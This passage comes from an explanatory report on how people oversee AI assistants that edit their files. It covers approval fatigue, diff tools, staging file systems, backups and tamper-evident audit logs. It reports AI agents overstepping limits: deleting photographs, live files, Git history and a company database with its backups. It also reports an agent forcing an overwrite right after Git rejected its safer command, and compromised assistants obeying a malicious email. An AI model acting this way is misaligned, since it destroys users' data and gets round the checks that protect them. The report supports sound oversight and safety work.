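At the end, the researchers would restore the notes and show each participant every change. In the autocomplete experiment, telling people about the bias did not undo its effect, so the researchers should also test the participants again some weeks later to check that nobody still believes the false entries.

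## How far people trust and check their assistants

Showing users exactly what their assistant changed helps only if they read it. Developers' records and several experiments give some idea of how often people do so. Surveys show how carefully people say they check, which may differ from how carefully they actually check.

### Approval rates in everyday use

The largest published figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every one will also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but people may find more to dislike in a plan than in a single command.

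Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Experienced users skip approval more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

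The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the work as it happens. That may be true, but people interrupt when something looks wrong or slow, and a changed dose in a health file looks normal and causes no delay.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 73.9% of 115 software practitioners said they manually review an assistant's changes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking instead of full review. Both findings can be true if "review" often means a quick look. These figures don't include how often users opened a proposed edit before accepting it.

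Prompts are also becoming rarer. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's earlier description of the Claude Code version, edits to files inside the project folder skip the check because users can review them through version control. If the woman kept her health file in such a folder, neither she nor the check would review the new metformin dose before the assistant saved it.

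### How approval fatigue works

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 200 times and one request is harmful. For the other 199, reading the request before approving it takes longer and changes nothing, so the user learns that reading is a waste of time. The harmful request appears in the same box with the same button, and she approves it out of habit. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

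Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so repetition may not explain the whole fall. More importantly, about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals.

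In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) also found that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group had to approve every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

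The group with rules let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for the group that had to approve every action. People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 81% of them, and then mostly said yes when asked. Perhaps setting rules had already made them feel protected, though Yan didn't test this. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

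The content of prompts probably matters as well as the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four displays, with 20 volunteers using each. In one scenario, the user had told the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached report contained the raw invoices.

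| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

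The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Adding information seems to have helped more, but each decision took about 17 seconds longer with the last display than with the first, or about an extra 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Few people would keep that up for routine edits, so better prompts will probably work only if there are also fewer of them.

### What people say about access and what they approve

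Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then recruited survey participants through industry contacts and online forums. They asked which permissions people were more likely to grant, which they were less likely to grant and which they would never grant. Of the 107 who answered, 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. Nearly all (98.1%) were more likely to grant read-only access, and 69.2% were less likely to let an assistant delete files.

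These were programmers, who may know more about the risks than other people and may have been thinking of coding assistants that don't need to read their mail. Yan's participants were closer to the general public. Of the 35 who set rules, 10 chose "never" for access to private information, 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". The category covered private messages and bank transactions, so these choices don't show how people feel about health records in particular.

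Choosing "ask" gave people little protection. When the assistant asked those 23 people for permission to read private messages, 17 agreed, although the task didn't require it, and 15 agreed to let it read their bank transactions. This didn't contradict their earlier choice, since "ask" leaves the decision open, and nobody's real messages were involved. But a survey that counted them as cautious about private data would poorly predict what they approved minutes later.

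### Complacency with older machines and with assistants

Researchers studied similar behaviour in pilots and control-room operators long before language models existed. People tend to watch an automatic system less closely once it has worked well for a while, and may then miss its rare failures. Psychologists call this complacency. In a 1997 paper on humans and automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the term *misuse* for relying too much on a machine and *disuse* for neglecting one that works.

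In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with AI assistants that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a mail assistant obeyed a malicious email, sent out private information and deleted the evidence. Participants later answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often check what an AI produces. Yet only 8.6% noticed a problem when the only warning was a notice at the start. The rate rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Participants rated a medical report as the most serious task, but noticed the manipulation only 7.3% of the time. One said they had been "more focused on solving problems". Some of the manipulations left few visible signs, so the low rates don't mean that everyone else looked and missed them.

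Unlike an autopilot, an assistant writes an account of its work, which can wrongly reassure people. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people order food through an assistant that controlled a web browser. The log for one order listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

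The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster with it. Their accuracy barely improved, however, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the assistant was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the assistant's process seemed reasonable. A sample of 12 may have been too small to detect a real gain in accuracy.

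### A reminder that people trusted

People who trust a device may also stop keeping a task in mind themselves. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested this on 320 students in two closely matched experiments. The students memorised word pairs such as DUNE and MANOR, then spent several minutes deciding whether strings of letters were real words. Whenever DUNE appeared, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR. The program occasionally asked what they were thinking about.

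In a first session, two groups were promised on-screen reminders of the pairs and received them. Before the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that it would certainly get reminders and the other that it had a 50% chance of getting them. A third group was never told about reminders and received none. The first two groups then received the reminders in one experiment but not in the other.

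| What the group expected in session two | Thought checks that found them thinking of the word pairs | Correct responses, reminders provided | Correct responses, reminders withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 13% to 16% | 76% | 15% |
| 50% chance of reminders | 30% to 32% | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | 36% to 45% | 24% | 29% |

Students who were sure of a reminder thought about the word pairs much less than those who expected none. This difference didn't appear in the first session, so they seem to have cut back only after the reminders had proved reliable. When the reminders failed to appear, these students did worse than those who had never had any (15% compared with 29%). The evidence for this last result is modest, and Dupre and Ball call it suggestive.

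If this finding holds outside the laboratory, an assistant that silently deletes a blood test from someone's calendar could leave that person worse off than if they had never used a calendar, because they would have trusted the entry and stopped thinking about the appointment. However, the students in the experiment waited minutes instead of weeks, and the researchers withheld a reminder instead of deleting one that the students had written.

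The students who expected a 50% chance of a reminder thought about the word pairs more than those who were certain of one, which suggests that some doubt is useful. But they also gave less attention to the main task, and someone who doubted every calendar entry would lose much of the benefit of keeping a calendar.

### After a silent edit comes to light

If the woman trusts her file too much, the incorrect 850 mg stays there. If she finds that error and stops trusting any of the file, she may leave a correct entry, such as a latex allergy, off a hospital form. Parasuraman and Riley would call the second mistake disuse.

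Someone who finds an error in their records has reason to doubt some records more than others. The damage in DELEGATE-52 came mostly from a few bad edits, so one error is a reason to suspect the rest of the same edit. It is a much weaker reason to doubt files the assistant had no permission to change, or entries that match a copy from before it had access. The Waterloo participants kept trusting real words after the researchers pointed out a false one, but someone who comes across a wrong dose by accident doesn't know what else has changed.

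In Li and colleagues' survey, the 193 participants who reported earlier problems with AI rated their trust at 3.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.30 for the other 110. Those who had experienced problems also reported checking more (4.31 compared with 3.82), but were nearly as confident that they could spot problems (3.96 compared with 4.11).

These figures come from a single survey, so they can't show that the problems caused the lower trust. People who check more also find more errors, which could produce the same pattern. Nearly all participants still used AI assistants at least occasionally, so the survey probably missed most people who had given up on them.

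Trust probably recovers as people use an assistant without noticing further trouble. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a tool. Experience is a reasonably good guide to errors that people notice, such as a missing folder, but a poor guide to silent edits, because an assistant whose changes go unnoticed seems the same to users as one that makes no unrequested changes. The woman could regain her confidence over six months in which she noticed no problems, while her file got worse.

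A list of changes would give a user better evidence. One interviewee said he steps in when an assistant claims to have done something but doesn't show him the changes, which suggests that showing them helps to maintain trust. That trust may not always be deserved, though. Participants who saw more became stricter in Hossain and colleagues' study, but in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study they became more confident in wrong answers.

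Neither experiment measured trust before and after people discovered a silent edit. To find out whether a list of changes repairs trust, researchers would have to record whether people rely on correct entries again and whether they catch the next false one. Reported trust could rise even if nobody read the list.

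## Comparing, holding back and undoing changes

An assistant's own list of changes may be incomplete. A user can get a complete list by using an ordinary program to compare the current file with a copy saved before the edit. The program doesn't use a language model, so the result doesn't depend on what the assistant noticed or reported.

### How a diff works

A diff program finds the lines that two versions share and reports all the others. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) described the basic method behind GNU diff, a widely used free program. The method looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of lines that occurs in both files in the same order, even if other lines come in between.

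Suppose the old file has *N* lines, the new file has *M*, and the longest common subsequence has *L*. The program must delete *N* − *L* old lines and insert *M* − *L* new ones, so the shortest possible list of changes has length

*D* = *N* + *M* − 2*L*

Myers's example uses letters instead of lines. The sequences "abcabba" and "cbabac" share the subsequence "caba", so *D* = 7 + 6 − 8 = 5. Three deletions and two insertions turn the first into the second.

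The program finds the subsequence by searching a grid with the old text along the top and the new text down the side. A step to the right deletes an item, and a step down inserts one. Where the two texts match, a diagonal step keeps the item without counting as a change. The program looks for a route from the top left corner to the bottom right with no deletions or insertions, then with one, then with two, and stops when it finds one. It stores only the furthest point reached on each diagonal, so it is fast when the versions are nearly alike.

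A plain comparison lists the changes needed to turn the old text into the new text, so it can't leave out an altered line. Some optional settings remove that guarantee. GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023) describes one that ignores all spaces within a line, so "take 1 50 mg tablet" and "take 150 mg tablet" count as the same.

### Finding two errors in a reordered file

The method depends on order, so moving lines produces a long list of differences even if every line is intact. GNU's example is a file with the lines "a", "b" and "c", and another with the same lines in reverse. If diff treats "b" as the common line, it reports that "a" became "c" and "c" became "a".

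The woman's health file had 40 lines before the edit and has 39 now, of which 38 are intact. If 12 of the intact lines were already in the right order relative to one another, then *D* = 40 + 39 − 24 = 55. Only three of the 55 marked lines matter: the old metformin line, the new metformin line and the missing penicillin line. The other 52 marks are for 26 intact lines that moved, each marked once as a deletion and once as an insertion. The two metformin lines may be far apart in the list, so she could easily mistake them for another line that moved.

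If she sorts copies of both versions alphabetically before comparing them, the intact lines match up. Now *L* = 38 and *D* = 40 + 39 − 76 = 3:

```
- metformin: 500 mg
+ metformin: 850 mg
- penicillin: rash, 2011
```

Sorting discards the original order, which sometimes carries meaning. If the file had the headings "Current" and "Stopped", the comparison would not show that a drug had moved from one heading to the other. Sorting also fails if the assistant rewrote the dates in a standard format, because every line with a reformatted date would count as different.

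A field-by-field comparison can handle both problems. A program splits each entry into its date, item, dose and heading, pairs the entries that belong together, and compares their fields. It would report one changed dose and one missing entry, and list the reformatted dates separately. But somebody first has to define the fields and choose how to pair entries. Two metformin prescriptions from different years have the same item name, so the program would also need the date to tell them apart.

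Programmers have the same trouble when they move blocks of code. In *diff.c*, a change to Git's comparison program, Beller (2017) calls it "quite tedious" to check that nobody altered a block while moving it. The change gives moved lines their own colours. In the health file, this would distinguish the 26 moved lines from the three that the woman needs to read.

### Spreadsheets, photographs and databases

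Line-by-line comparison works only on text. If the first part of either file contains a byte that text normally doesn't, GNU diff reports only whether the files differ. Git's documentation shows the same result for Word documents. It recommends converting them to plain text first, but warns that the comparison will then miss changes in formatting. If the woman marked discontinued drugs by crossing them out, the converted text could look the same after an assistant removed the crossing-out.

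A spreadsheet cell can display the same number after its formula has gone, as happened in one of Wu and Wu's tests. Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare should catch the lost formula, because it checks values, formulas and formatting cell by cell, according to the company's *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare*. It also compares hidden sheets and the small programs stored in a workbook, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*. But the program comes only with business editions of Office, so someone who keeps a household budget may not have it. It also displays hidden sheets along with the others, so a hidden sheet that merely became visible might not stand out.

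Git can compare the descriptive data stored with two versions of a photograph. In the documentation's example, the file grew from 70 to 94 kB and the image shrank from 1,058 by 889 pixels to 1,056 by 827, but this comparison does not reveal what the picture now shows. A program that subtracts one version's pixels from the other's could highlight a retouched area, but cropping the photograph or saving it again can change nearly every pixel.

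Contacts and calendars are usually stored in databases, where the order of records has no meaning, so the practical way to compare two versions is to export both as text, with one record per line sorted by identification number, and then run a diff. A live calendar also keeps changing for legitimate reasons, so the longer the user waits between exports, the more of her own changes she will have to separate from the assistant's.

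### Why reading a sample is not enough

A user without a comparison program might read part of the file instead. Suppose the woman has 400 lines of notes and the assistant has altered two. If she picks 40 lines at random, the chance that she misses both is

(360 ÷ 400) × (359 ÷ 399) ≈ 81%

So she would see at least one of the two altered lines about 19% of the time, and both about 1% of the time. Reading half the file would raise the chance of seeing at least one to 75%, and she would have to read 311 of the 400 lines to raise it to 95%.

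Those figures assume that she recognises an altered line when she reads it. Students in Risko and colleagues' study rejected inserted words only 22% of the time, even with the file open. At that rate, her chance of catching at least one altered line in a sample of 40 would be about 4%. Checking each line against an old copy would remove that problem, but if she had an old copy, she could have a program compare all 400 lines.

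A sample also has to come from the right version of the file. To find a missing line such as the penicillin entry, she would have to sample lines from the old file and look for them in the new one.

Spot checks are much better at detecting widespread damage than a few changed lines. If the assistant had altered 40 of the 400 lines, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread damage, but weak evidence that the assistant hasn't changed two lines.

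### How YoloFS holds changes back

A comparison made after a change may come too late if somebody has already acted on the file. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues introduced with their survey of complaints, is meant to prevent this. It sits between the assistant and the computer's ordinary file system, and every command the assistant runs must go through it. Its rules therefore apply to what a command does to files, however the command is worded.

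YoloFS holds changes back by *staging* them. When the assistant edits a file, YoloFS writes the new contents to a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the assistant deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The assistant sees the files as if its changes had been made, so it can keep working with them. At the end, the user sees which files the assistant added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or leave them staged and decide later. The assistant cannot commit or discard changes itself.

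YoloFS also takes a *snapshot* after every command and gives the assistant a summary of what that command changed. If the summary looks wrong, the assistant can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Ordinary rollback systems discard everything after the point they restore. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, this destroys the evidence of the mistake, so YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps. The user can inspect them later, and the assistant can go back to them if the rollback was a mistake.

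Some harm happens as soon as a program reads a file, for instance when a password leaks, and no snapshot can reverse that. YoloFS handles this with *progressive permission*. Each folder or file has one of five settings:

- "allow" permits reading and writing.
- "read-only" permits reading but blocks changes.
- "write-ask" permits reading and asks the user before any change.
- "ask" asks before reading as well.
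- "deny" blocks everything.

A file without its own setting takes the setting of the nearest folder above it. When a command reaches a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's location, the type of access and the program responsible. She can answer for that occasion only or make a lasting rule, so she doesn't have to plan every permission in advance. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

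Zhong and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose project includes a malicious add-on. The command to build the project looks routine, but the add-on tries to read the programmer's private login key. YoloFS pauses the attempt and asks whether to allow it. In their account, the assistant then sees in the summary that access was refused, recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and uses a different add-on.

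A permission prompt would do little to protect the health file. If the woman set the file to "write-ask", she would be asked whether the assistant could change it, and she would say yes because she had asked it to. Staging would help more, since the original would still be there when she reviewed the result. But the displayed changes could still run to 55 lines, so she would want to compare sorted copies before committing.

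### What the tests of YoloFS found

Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation, and a cleanup command also removed backup files. In three projects, the assistant could foresee the damage by reading one short script. In the others, the harmful step was in a chain of scripts or in a compiled program with no readable source.

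With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 projects without being told to look for anything destructive. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but they stayed staged and the real files were intact. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other. Codex asked the user in all 11, but the researchers didn't count that as a success because the prompts showed the command but not its hidden effects.

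The three projects in which Claude accepted the damage most resemble a silent edit. In one, a deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which Claude noticed but took for a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script overwrote the settings, and Claude judged the new ones safe. Both times, Claude had the full list of changes but misjudged them. A changed dose in a file that the assistant was supposed to edit would probably look just as normal.

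Those three cases depend on the user, but in the tests an automatic program answered the prompts instead of real users. The researchers counted damage as correctable if it was still waiting for review, and did not test whether a person would have spotted it.

They also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, to see whether YoloFS got in the way:

| Assistant | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
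|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

People quickly tire of permission prompts, and YoloFS cut Claude Code's by more than half. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none. Outside the folder, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. The reduction might be smaller for someone whose letters, photographs and accounts are in different places. It could also be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers told every assistant to use shell commands, for which Claude Code usually asks permission.

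The slowdown was small. Reading and writing ran within about 2% of the normal rate. In a large programming job, saving more than 100,000 files at the end took about 3.5 seconds longer than usual.

The evidence is still thin for personal files. The damaged projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easy to notice, and the researchers tried YoloFS with only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. YoloFS runs only on Linux. It covers only local files, so an edit to an online calendar would take effect at once. When the user commits a change, the new version replaces the old one, so YoloFS can't restore the original if someone discovers a wrong dose six months later.

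### Undo, version history and backups

Some assistants have their own undo command. OPENDEV, the programming assistant in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, logs the earlier contents of every file it creates, changes or deletes, and can restore them with one command. The log covers only changes made with OPENDEV's editing tools, so it also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files, in case a shell command changed them. Its developers say that users rarely need to go back further than the last dozen or so operations. That may be true of programmers, who run their code within minutes, but the owner of a health file could need a version from many operations earlier.

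Most people will rely on features they already have:

| Method | What it preserves | How long | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes in a word processor | Each insertion and deletion, marked in the text | Until someone accepts or rejects it | Edits by a program that writes the file directly |
| Recently deleted files in iCloud | Whole files that someone removed | 30 days | A changed line in a file that still exists |
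| Version history in a storage service | Earlier versions of each file | Varies by service and plan | Changes older than the limit |
| Git on the same computer | Versions that someone chose to save | Until someone deletes them | Work not yet saved to Git |
| A separate backup | Copies made at set times | As long as the owner keeps them | Anything that changed between copies |

Tracked changes can miss an assistant's edits. If an assistant produces a new document without using the word processor's tracking, the document has no marks and looks as if nobody changed it. Comparing it with an old copy shows the changes.

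The trash folder also protects less than people expect. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, points out that Claude Cowork deleted the Davidov family's photographs with terminal commands, which bypass the Mac's trash. Docker puts the number of deleted files between 15,000 and 27,000.

Time limits on keeping old versions matter more for a silent edit than for a missing folder, because nobody is looking for the old version yet. Suppose the woman opens her health file every 120 days, and the assistant's edit falls on a random day in between. Even if she spots the error as soon as she opens the file, a service that keeps old versions for 30 days will still have the right one only 25% of the time, and one that keeps them for 90 days will have it 75% of the time. A backup that keeps only the latest copy would help even less. Keeping one copy a month for several years would take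 up almost no space for a text file.

### Keeping the old copy out of the assistant's reach

The developer whose live files Claude Code deleted in September 2026 had his Git history on the same computer. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the deletion also reached Git's "objects", "refs" and "logs" folders, which hold the saved contents of files, the pointers to each line of work, and a record of where those pointers used to be. Sift's *When an AI Coding Agent Destroys Your Repo*, an unsigned guide, says that Git keeps this last record for 90 days by default so that users can recover discarded versions. That didn't help here, because the assistant had deleted the record too. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly. Doing so could have given him a copy on GitHub's servers.

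Backups stored remotely can still be lost if they are kept with the original data. In April 2026, a Cursor assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to its founder, Jeremy Crane. The database was on a cloud service called Railway. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the latest backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, which Crane hadn't known. The newest backup he could recover at that point was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Both articles rely on what Crane posted.

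An assistant that can update a remote copy may also be able to overwrite it. Karakun (2026), a software company, describes a session in which Claude tried to replace a project's history on a server. Claude first used a form of the command that fails if the server has changes the user's computer hasn't yet downloaded, and Git rejected it for that reason. Claude immediately repeated the command in a form that overwrites regardless, without checking what was on the server.

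A backup protects against changes by the assistant only if the assistant can't alter or delete it with the permissions and passwords it has. That rules out a backup drive while it is plugged in and writable, and an online folder that the assistant can manage. A drive kept in a drawer is protected, as is a service that accepts new copies from the computer but requires a separate login to remove old ones. The owner should also restore a file now and then, because a list of file names doesn't prove that the contents are still there, as the September case showed.

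### Using a second model to check

A comparison program can find every difference between two texts, but it can't identify which ones matter. This is a limitation when the woman has asked for a clearer description of her symptoms, because every sentence may have changed. A second model could read both versions and look for facts that were added, lost or altered.

How well a checker works probably depends a great deal on the information it receives. Advani's checkers, which read the conversation rather than a list of changes, were little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. In the YoloFS tests, Claude did much better once it had a list of the files each command had changed, although it was reviewing its own work. The experiments used different tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the list.

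Checking a command is less reliable than checking its result. Karakun describes another session in which a series of ordinary Git commands emptied two repositories and started a live deployment. No single command looked dangerous, and the company warns that an automatic safety check could miss such a result.

Two models may also make the same mistake. If an assistant fails to notice 10% of its harmful changes and an independent checker also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if the checker misses half of what the assistant missed, because both rate the same changes as plausible, 5% get through. A checker from another company might miss fewer of the same changes, though nobody appears to have measured this for personal files. Text hidden in a document could mislead both the assistant and the checker.

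It therefore makes sense to have an ordinary program find the differences and the model sort them. With the health file, the program would reduce the 79 lines in the two versions to three lines, which the woman could read herself. With a long rewritten document, the checker could quote the old and new wording of each passage it flags as a change in meaning. A text search could then confirm that the quotations are genuine, but not that the list is complete.

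### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a file does not reverse what people did while it was wrong. If a doctor has already read the 850 mg figure and written a prescription from it, the woman has to tell the doctor as well as correct the file. Deleting an email from the sent folder does not delete the recipient's copy. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient may still remember what the first one said. A cancelled meeting can be restored to the calendar, but the guests may have received the cancellation and made other plans.

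For such actions, Zhong and colleagues recommend asking the user beforehand. An email assistant could write drafts and let the user send them. This works like staging, since the user can check the exact message, recipient and attachments before sending. A short delay before sending is a weaker protection because it helps only if the user is watching the screen and notices a mistake, such as a wrong address. If the assistant works through the inbox overnight, it will have sent everything by morning.

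## Logs, provenance records and legal duties to keep them

The woman can compare the health file with an old copy and see that her recorded metformin dose changed from 500 mg to 850 mg. She can't tell from this whether the assistant, another program or she herself changed it. An audit log, which records who did what to which data and when, could show who or what made the change.

### What an entry must contain

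The log has to answer the question "who changed this line, when, and on whose instruction?" For the metformin edit, that takes roughly these details:

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The program, its version and the account it used | The assistant, version 4.2, on the woman's account |
| What? | The file, the old text and the new text | Health file: "metformin: 500 mg" became "metformin: 850 mg" |
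| When? | A time from a clock the assistant can't set | 14 September 2026, 09:15:07 |
| On whose instruction? | The user's message, and any approval with its exact wording | "Put these lines in date order"; approval to edit the file |
| What had the assistant read? | Every file, email and web page it had opened for the task | The health file and one email from a clinic |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for AI agents sets seven minimum fields for a log entry. These include the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. An entry that met this minimum could record an edit to the health file but leave out the old and new doses.

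The instruction is the hardest part to record well. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email its assistant sends outside the firm. Its policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment, recorded on a separate server. The assistant emails a document to a press address after somebody confirms the action in its chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered a click under a particular account.

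The log might contain the woman's genuine approval to "edit the health file". An approval that included the new dose would be much better evidence that she accepted it, although she might still have clicked without reading.

### Who should write the log

The model shouldn't write the log, because it would leave out any change it hadn't noticed. The harness is a better choice because it handles every tool call, but its records can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

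They also found gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness. If the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, so they did not damage any files, but nothing in the records showed that they were missing.

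When a fault in Cursor emptied users' files, the assistant's tool calls showed only reads. The software that stores the files could have recorded that they were now empty, but it usually has no record of what the user asked for. A complete record therefore needs entries from both the storage software and the harness that runs the assistant, with a shared identifier that links each request to its effect.

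Two separate records can also be checked against each other. Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the harness, covering all its traffic with the model, every program it started and every file it changed. A simple program then looked for items that appeared in only one record. Using rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

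In an earlier test, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records until the researchers added exceptions, which they wrote after seeing those records. All the tests used programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, which are far simpler than months of edits to someone's notes.

Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of genuine ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of genuine ones. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so crude tampering might be easier to catch.

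### Building a hash chain

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a change by rewriting the entry that records it. A *hash chain* makes this rewriting detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to find a second text with the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces hashes of 64 characters, however long the text is.

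In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the hash before it as well as the entry's own text:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry has no predecessor, so the log starts from a fixed value. The example system in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this.

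The table shows three log entries for the health file, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman added "penicillin: rash, 2011" | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | The assistant changed "metformin: 500 mg" to "metformin: 850 mg" | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | The assistant removed "penicillin: rash, 2011" | 7be0 | d952 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the changed dose and rewrites the second entry as "The assistant moved the metformin line". A checking program recalculates the hashes from the top:

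1. The first entry still produces a41c, which matches the log.
2. The new text of the second entry produces 19f6, but the log has 7be0, so the program reports a mismatch.
3. If the forger replaces 7be0 with 19f6 as the second entry's own hash, the mismatch moves to the third entry, which still gives 7be0 as the previous hash.
4. If the forger corrects that too, the third entry produces 5c3a, but the log has d952.
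5. If the forger also replaces d952 with 5c3a, every hash in the log matches again.

A forger who can rewrite everything from the altered entry onwards can therefore produce a log that passes the check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Without the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and the log no longer has any record of the missing allergy.

### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

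The woman can detect both forgeries if she has a copy of d952 that the forger can't change. The rewritten log ends in 5c3a and the shortened one in 7be0, so neither matches her copy. Because each hash depends on all the earlier ones, she can use this one value to check the whole log up to that point. She could print the value or send it to a friend. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, suggests sending it to a public log or to a storage service that blocks overwriting.

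Storing a copy of the log's latest hash elsewhere protects only the entries that existed when the user made the copy. If the user's computer sends the hash to outside storage every midnight, a forger at noon could still rewrite that morning's entries. Sending it after every edit would close most of this gap, and a hash is so short that this would take almost no bandwidth or storage.

The outside copy also has to be under someone else's control. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, if one organisation runs both the log and the check on it, everyone else still has to trust that organisation. If an assistant's maker kept the log and the only copy of the latest hash, it could rewrite both after a complaint.

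Crosby and Wallach pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log. They also considered a dishonest log keeper who shows different versions of the log to different people. Each version could pass every check on its own, so the people who hold the hashes have to compare them, or the keeper has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

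### Merkle trees and the 20 hashes

To check one entry of a hash chain against the latest hash, a computer must recalculate every later hash. This is almost instant for the few hundred edits in a health file's log, but slow for a company that keeps one log for millions of users.

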